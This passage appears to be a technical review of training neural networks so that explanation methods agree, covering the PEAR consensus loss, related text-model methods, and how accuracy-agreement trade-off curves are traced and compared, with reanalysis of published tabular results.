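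One flaw in the comparison is that networks with λ of 0 or 0.25 trained for 30 passes through the data, while those with a higher λ trained for 50. Some of the change between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 could therefore come from the extra training. That seems unlikely to explain a rise from 56% to 79%, but training an ordinary network for 50 passes would have shown whether it does. Schwarzschild and colleagues also put only one pair of explainers into the loss, so it is unknown whether another pair would transfer as well.

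Experiments with other losses suggest that improving one explainer does not automatically improve others. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes text classifiers trained so that their explanations would pick out the words that people had marked as important. Training on attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much each word contributes to the representation of another, raised attention's score for finding those words from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but the score of Gradient × Input barely changed, from 50.7 to 50.6. Training can probably change a network's attention weights without much effect on how its output depends on the words. But even training directly on Gradient × Input raised its score only to 53.8, so gradient-based explanations may just be harder to change.

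*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) aimed to make language models rely on the same parts of the input when explaining an answer as when giving it. On 10,880 examples, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed on which explanation was the most consistent only about a fifth of the time, so a model tuned to look consistent under one explainer may not look consistent under another.

### Agreement in text models without a consensus loss

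Schwarzschild and colleagues were the first to train for agreement explicitly, but Jukić and colleagues had already raised it by a different route. They suspected that explainers disagree about text because a network mixes information from the whole sentence into its internal representation of each word, which makes it hard to trace credit back to individual words. Their remedy, called tying, penalises the distance between a word's internal representation hₜ and its original input vector eₜ:

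Tying loss = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where T is the number of words. The loss involves no explainers, so it avoids both second derivatives and soft ranks.

They applied it to a Bi-LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant of each. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between explainers, and the F1 score, a measure of classification quality for which 1 is perfect. Each cell shows the ordinary network first and the tied one second.

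| Dataset | Bi-LSTM, agreement | Bi-LSTM, F1 | DistilBERT, agreement | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 0.66, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.31, 0.57 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.65, 0.86 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.28, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.82 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.52, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.92, 0.91 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.36, 0.51 | 0.86, 0.88 |

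Agreement rose in all eight cases, and F1 never fell by more than 0.03. The design partly guaranteed that small loss, because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within 0.03 of the ordinary network's score on validation data. They also measured agreement at the end of training, but F1 at the point where the network did best on the validation data. The agreement and F1 scores reported for each network can therefore describe different versions of it, and the version with the measured agreement may have lost more F1 than reported.

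A second penalty, conicity, discourages the internal representations of the words in a sentence from all pointing in the same direction. It was less reliable, raising the Bi-LSTM's agreement on TREC to 0.98 but lowering it on IMDB from 0.72 to 0.64.

### Later use and criticism of the consensus loss

Schwarzschild and colleagues released PEAR as a Python package, but no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reused or extended its loss, on tables, images or text, or with transformers. Recent methods that train on explanations have related but different aims, and each could leave two explainers disagreeing as much as before. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) matches a text model's Integrated Gradients to attributions from an outside source. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes an image model's attributions more stable under image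 flips but slightly lowers its accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) smooths a network's internal feature maps to stabilise gradient-based explanations.

There is little published criticism of PEAR. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), a thesis, objects that nobody had tested the resulting explanations with users, and proposes measuring the similarity of explanations instead of training for it. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede the lack of user testing. It is not yet known whether people make better judgements with a PEAR-trained network.

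A more basic objection follows from the survey by Sarpong and Commey, who argue that it would be strange for explainers to agree when they compute different quantities. Gradient and Integrated Gradients compute different quantities, so they disagree about the product x₁ · x₂ even though both are correct. The consensus loss penalises a network for learning that product even if the data follow it.

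In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) cite the PEAR paper as evidence that explainers disagree, but they do not change the network. Instead, they divide the inputs into regions where explainers agree. For example, if a network computes 3x₁x₂ and x₂ is always 1 or −1, splitting on x₂ leaves a linear effect of x₁ in each region, 3x₁ when x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1. The predictions and accuracy stay the same, but each explanation holds only within its region.

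## How accuracy-agreement curves are traced and compared

A network trained with PEAR at one value of λ gives one pair of numbers, its accuracy and its agreement. To learn how much accuracy falls as agreement rises, a developer needs many pairs and a way to tell whether one set is better than another. Methods for both come from multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of choosing when there is more than one goal.

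### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a developer has trained three networks and measured their test accuracy and pairwise rank agreement, both in percent:

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 78 |
| C | 79 | 90 |

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. With a for accuracy and g for agreement, network i dominates network j when

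aᵢ ≥ aⱼ and gᵢ ≥ gⱼ, with at least one strict inequality

None of the three networks dominates another, because each gain in agreement comes with a loss of accuracy. B would dominate a fourth network at (80, 75), so there would be no reason to choose the fourth.

The Pareto front is the set of pairs that no available alternative dominates. A, B and C form the front of these three networks, but if a better training method produced a network at (81, 90), it would dominate all three. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish the true front over the whole search space from the estimated front that a search finds.

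### Weighted sums and what they miss

The simplest way to trace a curve is to give each goal a weight, find the network with the best total, and repeat with other weights:

maximise w·a + (1 − w)·g, for w between 0 and 1

This is called scalarisation, because it turns two goals into one number. PEAR does it with losses, using λ as the weight of the consensus loss. If both weights are positive, nothing dominates the winner, since a network that did would have a higher total. The converse is false, however: a network can be undominated and still not win at any weight. B is an example:

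B beats A if 80w + 78(1 − w) > 81w + 70(1 − w), so w < 8/9 ≈ 0.889

B beats C if 80w + 78(1 − w) > 79w + 90(1 − w), so w > 12/13 ≈ 0.923

No weight satisfies both conditions. As w rises, the winner changes directly from C to A at w = 10/11. On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (80, 80).

A sweep over weights can miss much more than one network. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which a single number x between 0 and π/2 is chosen to make both cos(x) and sin(x) small. Every x is undominated, because lowering one raises the other. But minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) gives x = π/2 for every weight c below 1, and x = 0 for every c above 1. A sweep over a thousand weights would find only the two ends of a continuous curve.

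Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) found something similar on real data in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They fitted 100,000 linear models, each with a random weighting of three tasks. Each task was to predict a torque of a robot arm. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well at the expense of the rest, while two specialised optimisers found balanced solutions that the weighted sums had missed. The models had a single hidden unit, so the tasks had to share very little capacity. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums did as well as specialised optimisers. It is not known how often accuracy-agreement curves have dents.

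They also propose a remedy: choosing between two networks at random for each input. Using A half the time and C the other half gives an average accuracy of 80 and an average agreement of 80, which beats B. This works when agreement is scored on each input and then averaged, but not for the tuning study's metric, which averages the attributions first. The random choice would also be hard to defend to a loan applicant whose result depended on it.

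Another drawback of weighted sums is that the balance between the terms depends on their units, even when the weights are equal. In their first combined objective, Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein gave prediction error and Spearman correlation equal weight. They observed that the correlation increasingly dominated the total as the error fell, which led them to try desirability functions as well.

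### Accuracy floors, desirability scores and searches

A developer who knows how much accuracy they need can turn it into a constraint:

maximise g subject to a ≥ a_min

With a floor of 80, this selects B. Ramirez and colleagues note that varying the floor can reach every undominated trade-off, including those in dents. A floor is also easy to interpret, whereas the effect of a weight is hard to predict. In one of their examples, a developer who wants to remove half of a network's connections needs seven complete training runs to find a penalty weight that does so.

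Accuracy changes in jumps, so a training program would put the limit on cross-entropy instead. One method adjusts the weight of the cross-entropy during training:

w ← max(0, w + η × (cross-entropy − limit))

The weight rises while the network violates the limit and falls when the network satisfies it with slack, and η sets how fast the weight changes. On the cosine example, this method found the right answer only with a damped update. A network that satisfies the limit on the training data may still violate it on new data. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) addresses this with testing procedures for choosing settings that keep one risk below a limit while minimising another.

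Desirability functions convert each measure to a score from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (as good as anyone needs). For a measure y that should be high, with a lowest acceptable value L and a target U, the score is

d(y) = 0 if y < L; ((y − L)/(U − L))ˢ if L ≤ y ≤ U; 1 if y > U

An exponent s above 1 gives little credit until y is close to the target, and one below 1 is more lenient. The overall score is the geometric mean, which for accuracy and agreement is

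D = √(d(a) × d(g))

If either score is zero, the total is zero, so excellent agreement cannot make up for unacceptable accuracy. Take s = 1, an accuracy range from 78 to 82 and an agreement range from 60 to 100. A then scores √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43, B scores √(0.5 × 0.45) = 0.47, and C scores √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. B has the highest total, although no weighted sum selects it. Each choice of limits and exponents selects only one network, so tracing a curve means varying the limits or exponents. Scores also stop rising above the target, which can hide real differences. With an agreement target of 75, two networks with accuracy 80 would tie if one had agreement 78 and the other 90.

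A search over many configurations needs no weights or limits in advance. The developer trains networks with different settings, measures them all and keeps

{i : no network j in the search dominates i}

Karl and colleagues recommend this with random settings as a simple baseline, and Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein did it with 100 configurations spread across their search space. Such a search keeps B if it happens to train B, but most of the computing time is spent on networks the developer then discards, and the result cannot be better than the best networks in the sample.

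### Why a λ sweep does not establish the front

Schwarzschild and colleagues suppose that a Pareto front exists for accuracy and agreement, but they rightly caution that they "cannot assert" that their models lie on it. They describe their curves as the path that a network follows as λ changes.

Minimizing a weighted sum guarantees an undominated result only for the quantities in the sum. PEAR's loss combines cross-entropy with soft correlations between Gradient and Integrated Gradients, all measured on training data. The curves, however, use test data to measure accuracy and, for example, the pairwise rank agreement of LIME and SHAP. A network can therefore be undominated on its training losses and still be dominated on the measures in the curves.

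The guarantee also requires the best possible weights, and gradient-based training may stop at a much worse solution. Finally, all the networks share one architecture. A wider network, or one with a different activation function, might achieve more agreement at the same accuracy.

In the PEAR experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew curves for several values of μ, the share of the consensus loss that depends on ranks. In their main example, μ = 0.75 gave a better curve than either correlation alone, though the best value varied with the dataset and metric. Someone who saw only one of the worse curves could have mistaken its loss of accuracy for the minimum that agreement requires.

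Research on fairness has a more precise definition of the ideal curve. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) defines the best trade-off for a whole class of models, such as neural networks, at each accuracy threshold. The equivalent for agreement would be

G*(t) = the highest agreement of any network in the class with accuracy of at least t

Apart from measurement error, every trained network gives a lower bound on G*. B reaches 78% agreement at 80% accuracy, which shows that this level is possible but doesn't rule out 95%. A sweep can therefore show that a level of agreement is achievable at a given accuracy much more easily than it can show that a loss of accuracy is necessary. Earlier methods needed a separate training run for every point on the curve. The fairness paper trains a single model to estimate the whole curve and adds confidence intervals for the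 error in the estimate.

### Comparing two curves

Suppose a second training method produces one network, D, with an accuracy of 80.7 and an agreement of 82. The most direct comparison sets an accuracy floor and asks how much agreement each method can offer:

| Accuracy of at least | Best agreement among A, B and C | Agreement of D |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 90 | 82 |
| 80 | 78 | 82 |
| 81 | 70 | Not available |

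D is better for a developer who needs 80% accuracy, but not for one who needs 79% or 81%. Plots usually join the points with straight lines, which can be misleading. A line from A to C would suggest that a network with 80% accuracy and 80% agreement is available, but nobody has trained one.

A stricter test applies dominance to whole sets of networks. One set is better than another if, for every network in the other set, it contains one that is at least as good on both measures, and the reverse is not true. D dominates B but not A or C, so neither method's set is better by this test. This is always the case when the curves cross.

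Hypervolume forces a decision by reducing each curve to one number. The developer picks a reference point worse than every network, draws a rectangle from it to each network, and measures the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. (This reference point has nothing to do with the reference input of Integrated Gradients.) With the reference point at (78, 60), the area for A, B and C splits into three strips, each one accuracy point wide:

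(90 − 60) + (78 − 60) + (70 − 60) = 30 + 18 + 10 = 58

Without B, the middle strip is only 10 high and the area is 50. Hypervolume therefore gives B credit that no weighted sum would.

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, explain its popularity by a property that few other measures share, which is that a set that is better by dominance always has a larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance, and for curves that cross, the winner can depend on the reference point and the scale:

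| Agreement scale | Reference point | A, B and C | D | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rank agreement, % | (78, 60) | 58 | 59.4 | D |
| Kendall's τ × 100 | (78, 20) | 116 | 118.8 | D |
| Kendall's τ × 100 | (78, 0) | 176 | 172.8 | A, B and C |
| Pairwise rank agreement, % | (78.8, 68) | 16.4 | 26.6 | D |
| Halvings of disagreement, starting from 40% | (78, 0) | 3.28 | 3.11 | A, B and C |

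In the second row, converting agreement to Kendall's τ doubles both areas but doesn't change their order, because the reference point is rescaled too. Guerreiro and colleagues state this as a general property of rescaling. *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) seems to contradict them by calling hypervolume "extremely sensitive to poor problem scaling". The difference probably comes from how people choose the reference point. Someone working with τ might choose 0, the value for unrelated rankings, while someone working with percentages might choose 60. These are different points, and in the third row the change reverses the order.

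A distant reference point favours networks that are extreme on one measure, whereas a close one favours balanced networks. The fourth row uses a rule from *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which sets the reference point a tenth of the front's range beyond the front's worst value on each measure. D wins easily under this rule. The last row uses the same reference point as the first but a nonlinear scale, on which cutting disagreement from 40% to 20% counts as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. This favours C enough to change the winner.

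A hypervolume reported without its reference point and scale is therefore almost meaningless. Agreement at a few minimum accuracy levels is probably more useful to someone choosing a network, since it is in units they can judge.

### Error bars and repeated training

The gap between A and B is one percentage point of accuracy, and test data can easily produce a gap that size by chance. Bank Marketing, the smallest of the PEAR datasets, has 2,645 test examples. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from the choice of test examples is

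√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,645) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

Testing two networks on the same examples gives a more precise estimate of their difference in accuracy, because only examples that just one of them gets right affect it. If these make up 10% of the 2,645 test examples, the standard error of a small difference is about √(0.1/2,645), or 0.6 points, so a one-point gap is still less than two standard errors.

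Training adds a separate source of noise, since the random starting weights and the order of the examples change the final network. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different random seeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues average over "several" trials and report standard errors for accuracy, but they do not give the number of trials. Readers need that number to interpret the standard errors, because a 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean with five trials and 4.3 with three. Repeating the training does not reduce the error from a fixed test set.

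Agreement scores need error bars too, because they vary between random seeds and, for LIME and KernelSHAP, between repeated explanations of the same network. Two curves may be indistinguishable if their agreement scores are noisy, even when their accuracies clearly differ.

Averaging over seeds can also create a point that no network occupies. If one run at some λ gives (81, 70) and another gives (79, 90), the average is (80, 80), which neither run achieved. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, avoids this with the empirical attainment surface. For S runs and any target pair y, it computes

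α(y) = (number of runs with a network at least as good as y on both measures) / S

The boundary of the region where α is at least 0.5 marks the best combinations of accuracy and agreement that at least half of the runs reached, and the boundaries for 0.25 and 0.75 form a band around it. In the example, α(80, 80) is 0, so no run reached that combination. A developer who plans to train only once can use such a plot to estimate their chance of reaching a given combination.

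### The optimism of selected points

Keeping only the undominated networks biases the curve towards networks whose measurements happened to come out high. If 100 networks all had a true accuracy of 80 and a true agreement of 80, with independent measurement errors of about one point on each, about five of them would look undominated on average. The highest measured accuracy and the highest measured agreement would each be around 82.5, usually in different networks. A plot of the undominated networks would show a trade-off that does not exist, and if they were measured again, they would all score near 80 on both.

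The standard protection against optimistic results is to divide the data into three parts: training data, validation data for choosing networks, and test data for measuring the chosen networks. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein use such a split. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe only training and test sets. They chose μ = 0.75 by a coarse search but don't say which data they used for it. If they used the test data, their curves are slightly optimistic.

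Even with three parts, some of the chosen networks will dominate others on the test data, and dropping the dominated ones before drawing the curve can bias it. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a user has no test results when choosing and might have picked one of the dominated networks. They propose computing two hypervolumes from the test data. The optimistic one uses the chosen networks that no other chosen network dominates, and the pessimistic one uses those that dominate no other chosen network. One method counts as better only if its pessimistic value exceeds the other's optimistic value.

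They tried this on German Credit, tuning two types of classifier for precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds). Each range runs from the pessimistic to the optimistic hypervolume:

| Configurations tried | Random forest | Linear model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.597 to 0.599 | Linear model |
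| 100 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.563 to 0.580 | Random forest |
| 200 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.586 to 0.599 | Random forest |
| 500 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.564 to 0.592 | Undecided |

At 100 configurations, the figures from Feurer and colleagues separate the two models, although they call the result undecided. The result at 500 is more surprising because, between 200 and 500 configurations, the random forest's hypervolume on validation data rose from 0.643 to 0.656, while its pessimistic value on test data fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The longer search probably selected some models that did well on the validation data by chance.

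More data reduces this problem. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that if sample estimates of each objective are accurate enough, the models that are undominated on the sample approximate the truly undominated ones. German Credit is a hard case because its validation and test sets have only 200 applicants each. The PEAR test sets are 13 to 48 times as large, so selection should distort their curves less, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two curves could still be noise.

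## What agreement cost on three tabular datasets

Schwarzschild and colleagues' test accuracies for their PEAR networks are the most detailed published figures on how much accuracy networks lose when trained for explanation agreement. The networks predict whether a bank's customer will open a deposit account (Bank Marketing), whether house prices in a district are high or low (California Housing), or whether the price of electricity will rise or fall (Electricity). The results are from small networks trained in 2023 or earlier, so they may not apply to larger ones.

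### Accuracy at each value of λ

The table gives accuracy in percent, plus or minus one standard error, at μ = 0.75. The linear model is logistic regression, and λ = 0 denotes the ordinarily trained network.

| | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 74.35 ± 0.13 | 81.54 ± 0.18 | 73.34 ± 0.15 |
| λ = 0 | 79.07 ± 0.21 | 84.86 ± 0.18 | 81.30 ± 0.16 |
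| λ = 0.25 | 79.33 ± 0.13 | 83.58 ± 0.14 | 80.55 ± 0.14 |
| λ = 0.5 | 79.01 ± 0.09 | 83.16 ± 0.22 | 80.07 ± 0.11 |
| λ = 0.75 | 77.86 ± 0.42 | 82.46 ± 0.38 | 79.01 ± 0.44 |

At λ = 0.75, the networks had lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on Bank Marketing (about 32 extra mistakes on the test examples), 2.4 on California Housing (about 124) and 2.3 on Electricity (about 220).

Schwarzschild and colleagues call the loss acceptable because accuracy "stays well above linear models" even when λ is high. This is a fair description of Bank Marketing and Electricity. On California Housing, however, the network at λ = 0.75 is only 0.9 points more accurate than the linear model, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.4.

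### Losses as a share of the lead over a linear model

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these losses, because the networks had very different amounts to lose. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that if a network trained for agreement is less accurate than a linear model, the developer would do better to use the linear model. It follows that the most a developer can sensibly give up for agreement is the network's lead over the linear model. Write a₀ for the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network. The share of the lead lost at a given λ is then

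share lost = (a₀ − a_λ) / (a₀ − a_linear)

For California Housing at λ = 0.75, this is (84.86 − 82.46) / (84.86 − 81.54) = 2.40/3.32, or 72%.

| | Lead at λ = 0 | Lost at λ = 0.25 | Lost at λ = 0.5 | Lost at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 4.7 points | None | 1% | 26% |
| California Housing | 3.3 points | 38% | 51% | 72% |
| Electricity | 8.0 points | 9% | 15% | 29% |

At λ = 0.75, the network lost nearly the same number of points on California Housing and Electricity, but that was most of its advantage on California Housing and less than half of it on Electricity. If the errors are independent, the three shares in the last column have standard errors of about 10, 12 and 6 percentage points. California Housing's share is therefore clearly different from the other two, but the order of those two is uncertain.

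The share depends on the linear model as much as on the network, and the linear model may be slightly too weak. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so repeated runs on the same data should reach the same accuracy if they train long enough. These runs did not, which suggests that some stopped early or that the train-test split changed between runs. A developer could also give the linear model extra inputs, such as squares and products of features. A better linear model would reduce the network's lead, so the same loss of accuracy would be a larger share of it.

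Someone who would never use a linear model might prefer the relative increase in mistakes. At λ = 0.75, this is 6% on Bank Marketing, 16% on California Housing and 12% on Electricity. California Housing is still the worst case, but by a much smaller margin.

The gain in agreement per point of lost accuracy can be estimated for only one setting, California Housing with λ raised from 0 to 0.5. Pairwise rank agreement rose by 23 points between SmoothGrad and LIME, and by 9 points between Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, assuming that these networks used μ = 0.75, so each lost point corresponded to a gain of about 14 points of agreement for the first pair and 5 for the second. The accuracy loss is half of the network's lead over the linear model, though Schwarzschild and colleagues describe it as "only a small cost in accuracy".

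### Results that do not fit a smooth trade-off

Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks with a consensus loss based only on raw scores (μ = 0) or only on ranks (μ = 1):

| | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0, λ = 0.25 | 79.26 ± 0.12 | 81.75 ± 0.87 | 81.58 ± 0.17 |
| μ = 0, λ = 0.5 | 79.47 ± 0.14 | 80.25 ± 0.50 | 81.49 ± 0.14 |
| μ = 0, λ = 0.75 | 78.79 ± 0.19 | 82.79 ± 0.76 | 80.63 ± 0.19 |
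| μ = 1, λ = 0.25 | 79.27 ± 0.54 | 84.14 ± 0.38 | 80.92 ± 0.53 |
| μ = 1, λ = 0.5 | 79.19 ± 0.12 | 83.72 ± 0.19 | 79.65 ± 0.44 |
| μ = 1, λ = 0.75 | 77.53 ± 0.68 | 81.79 ± 0.60 | 78.68 ± 0.62 |

On Bank Marketing, there is no clear loss of accuracy up to λ = 0.5 at any μ. Of the six combinations with λ at 0.25 or 0.5, five were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, and the sixth was 0.06 points less accurate. All of these differences are small enough to be noise. A real loss of up to about half a point would be hard to detect with these standard errors, but that is only about a tenth of the network's lead. Some agreement therefore seems achievable on this dataset with almost no loss of accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not report test cross-entropy, so the networks' predicted probabilities could have become less well calibrated without this showing in the results.

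Electricity shows a similar pattern when μ = 0. Accuracy stays at or slightly above the ordinary network's 81.30% until λ = 0.75, where it drops by 0.7 points. When μ is 0.75 or 1, accuracy is already lower at λ = 0.25, although the drop at μ = 1 is within the noise.

California Housing with μ = 0 is the strangest case. Accuracy falls from 84.86% to 81.75% and then to 80.25%, which is 1.3 points below the linear model, before rising to 82.79% at λ = 0.75. The general claim that accuracy stays well above that of linear models is therefore wrong for this setting. It holds for all the networks with μ = 0.75, though only narrowly in one case. Two other California Housing networks matched the linear model within the margin of error, one with μ = 0 and λ = 0.25 and the other with μ = 1 and λ = 0.75.

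The rise at the end is suspicious, because perfect training would never produce one in the training loss. Write A for the cross-entropy, B for the consensus loss and r = λ/(1 − λ) for the weight of B relative to A. Perfect training minimises A + rB. Suppose that it gives (A₁, B₁) at a low weight r₁ and (A₂, B₂) at a higher weight r₂. Each solution is the best at its own weight, so

A₁ + r₁B₁ ≤ A₂ + r₁B₂

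A₂ + r₂B₂ ≤ A₁ + r₂B₁

Adding the two lines gives (r₂ − r₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≤ 0, so B₂ ≤ B₁. The first line then gives A₁ ≤ A₂, so a higher λ cannot lower the training cross-entropy.

Test accuracy is not training cross-entropy, so a small rise would mean little. A rise of 2.5 points more likely means that training went badly at λ = 0.5, or that the average came out low by chance. The standard errors with μ = 0 are also between 0.50 and 0.87 on California Housing but never above 0.19 on the other two datasets, so something made these runs unstable. The 80.25% result is a warning about using Pearson correlation alone, but it is poor evidence that agreement itself requires such a large loss of accuracy.

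### How many runs the averages contain

Schwarzschild and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged, but the number can often be worked out from the printed decimals. On Bank Marketing, the accuracy for μ = 0 and λ = 0.25 is 79.2565%, which is 2,096.33 correct answers out of 2,645. A single run has a whole number of correct answers, so an average ending in a third needs three runs or a multiple of three. When converted to correct answers, all 18 averages at μ = 0 and μ = 1 are whole numbers or end in one or two thirds. With six or nine runs each, some would almost certainly have ended in other fractions, so each of these averages comes from three runs.

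By the same arithmetic, the networks with μ = 0.75 and λ of 0.5 or 0.75 had nine runs each on Bank Marketing, and the ordinary networks had at least 18. So the main results are better supported than the comparison of μ values.

The 95% confidence interval for the unusual result on California Housing is 78.1% to 82.4%, which includes the linear model's 81.54%. That network was probably worse than the linear model, but its three runs are too few to be sure.

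Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard deviation between runs, a measure of how much a single network can differ from the average. On Bank Marketing, this is about 1.25 points at λ = 0.75 and 0.9 points for the ordinary networks, if those had 18 runs. The average loss of 1.2 points at λ = 0.75 is no bigger than the usual variation between runs, so a developer who trains one network of each kind could easily see a loss of three points, or no loss at all.

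### The best balance between ranks and raw scores

On Electricity, μ = 0 has the highest accuracy of the three values of μ at every λ. It is also the most accurate on Bank Marketing at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. On California Housing, μ = 1 is the most accurate and μ = 0 the least up to λ = 0.5. The order changes at λ = 0.75, but the differences there are within the noise.

However, accuracy alone does not show which μ is best. A network can keep its accuracy because the consensus loss had little effect on it, and then it will not have gained much agreement either. The right comparison is between whole trade-off curves. Schwarzschild and colleagues plot these in their appendix for all three datasets and all six agreement metrics, and no single μ is best in all of them.

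Some of this variation is expected from the definitions. At μ = 1, the loss does not directly reward matching signs, which should hurt results on sign agreement and signed rank agreement. Pearson correlation has an advantage on those two metrics because it accounts for signs. The Spearman term is closer to pairwise rank agreement, which ignores signs. A developer should therefore decide which kind of agreement matters before choosing μ.

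Schwarzschild and colleagues publish the agreement scores behind their curves only as plots. This makes it hard to calculate how much agreement each value of μ gained per point of accuracy lost, or to compare the curves by hypervolume. *pear xai*, by Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, provides notebooks for reproducing the results, which could supply the missing scores.

### Training length, features and choice of datasets

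Because the networks with λ above 0.25 trained for longer, comparing them with the others mixes the effect of λ with the effect of the extra training, which could raise accuracy or lower it through overfitting. Comparing networks that trained for the same number of passes avoids the problem. At μ = 0.75, the changes in accuracy were:

| | λ from 0 to 0.25 (30 passes) | λ from 0.5 to 0.75 (50 passes) |
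|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | +0.27 | −1.15 |
| California Housing | −1.28 | −0.70 |
| Electricity | −0.75 | −1.06 |

The accuracy losses in the first column for California Housing and Electricity are 5.6 and 3.6 times their standard errors, so training length cannot explain them. Increasing agreement lowered accuracy on those two datasets. The evidence from the second column is weaker, mainly because accuracy varied more at λ = 0.75.

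The results cover only part of the possible curve. Raising λ from 0.75 to 0.95 would increase the weight of the consensus loss relative to the cross-entropy more than sixfold. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some networks at λ = 0.95 to study the shape of the learned function, but they do not report those networks' accuracy.

The three datasets come from a benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022). Their paper, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, lists seven features for Bank Marketing and eight for California Housing, one more in each case than Schwarzschild and colleagues report, although the numbers of examples match exactly. Either the PEAR paper has two misprints or its networks were trained without one column from each of these two datasets, which could have lowered their accuracy.

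None of the three tables has more than eight features. With so few, a network has little chance to swap a feature that causes disagreement for another that carries the same information. Tables with dozens of overlapping features might allow more agreement at the same accuracy, but they also give explainers more ways to disagree.

The benchmark's selection rules also matter. According to *Trompt*, a 2023 paper on a network for tabular data, the benchmark leaves out datasets that are "too easy", removes missing values, balances the classes and drops categorical features with more than 20 values, among other things. These rules probably favour tables on which a flexible model beats a linear one. On an easier table, the linear model might do just as well, and the flexible model would have no accuracy lead to give up.

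### XGBoost and the case for using a network

Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that a plain neural network is an unlikely choice for tabular data. XGBoost is a more common choice. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The researchers included XGBoost in their comparison and credit it with high accuracy and strong agreement between explainers on many tabular datasets. In some cases, explainers agreed more on PEAR networks than on XGBoost, but the researchers call this point "tangential" and do not list XGBoost's accuracy.

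*Trompt* does list it for the same three datasets, along with two stronger networks. One is a ResNet, which has shortcut connections between layers, and the other is FT-Transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to table columns. The first three rows below come from Schwarzschild and colleagues and the last three from *Trompt*.

| | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
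|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 74.35 | 81.54 | 73.34 |
| PEAR, λ = 0.5, μ = 0.75 | 79.01 | 83.16 | 80.07 |
| Ordinary network | 79.07 | 84.86 | 81.30 |
| Tuned ResNet | 79.13 | 87.28 | 80.98 |
| Tuned FT-Transformer | 80.22 | 88.61 | 81.94 |
| Tuned XGBoost | 80.34 | 90.12 | 86.94 |

The two groups of results used different splits of the data, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But XGBoost is more than five points ahead of the ordinary network on California Housing and Electricity, even though it trained on at most 10,000 examples, fewer than the PEAR networks had. On both datasets, choosing the ordinary network over XGBoost loses more than twice as much accuracy as raising λ from 0 to 0.75. On Bank Marketing the gap is only 1.3 points. *TabM* (2024) reports a similar gap there, with XGBoost at 80.1% and a plain network at 78.6%.

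For a developer in 2023 who wanted both accuracy and agreement, XGBoost was therefore the obvious first model to try. If its explainers agreed at least as well as those of a PEAR network, it would match or beat the network on both measures on California Housing and Electricity. However, XGBoost's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and Gradient and Integrated Gradients can't explain it usefully. Its explainer agreement can be compared with a network's only by using explainers such as LIME and SHAP. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue for networks mainly on the grounds of flexibility, since a developer can add further goals to the training loss. They hope later work will produce networks with more agreement than XGBoost, and possibly more accuracy.

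The table also suggests that the ordinary network was a weak starting point on California Housing. A tuned ResNet was 2.4 points more accurate, the same amount the PEAR network lost at λ = 0.75. A better network might therefore be trained for more agreement and still match the ordinary network's accuracy. But it might equally lose more accuracy in that training, if its extra accuracy comes from the kind of complexity that makes explainers disagree.

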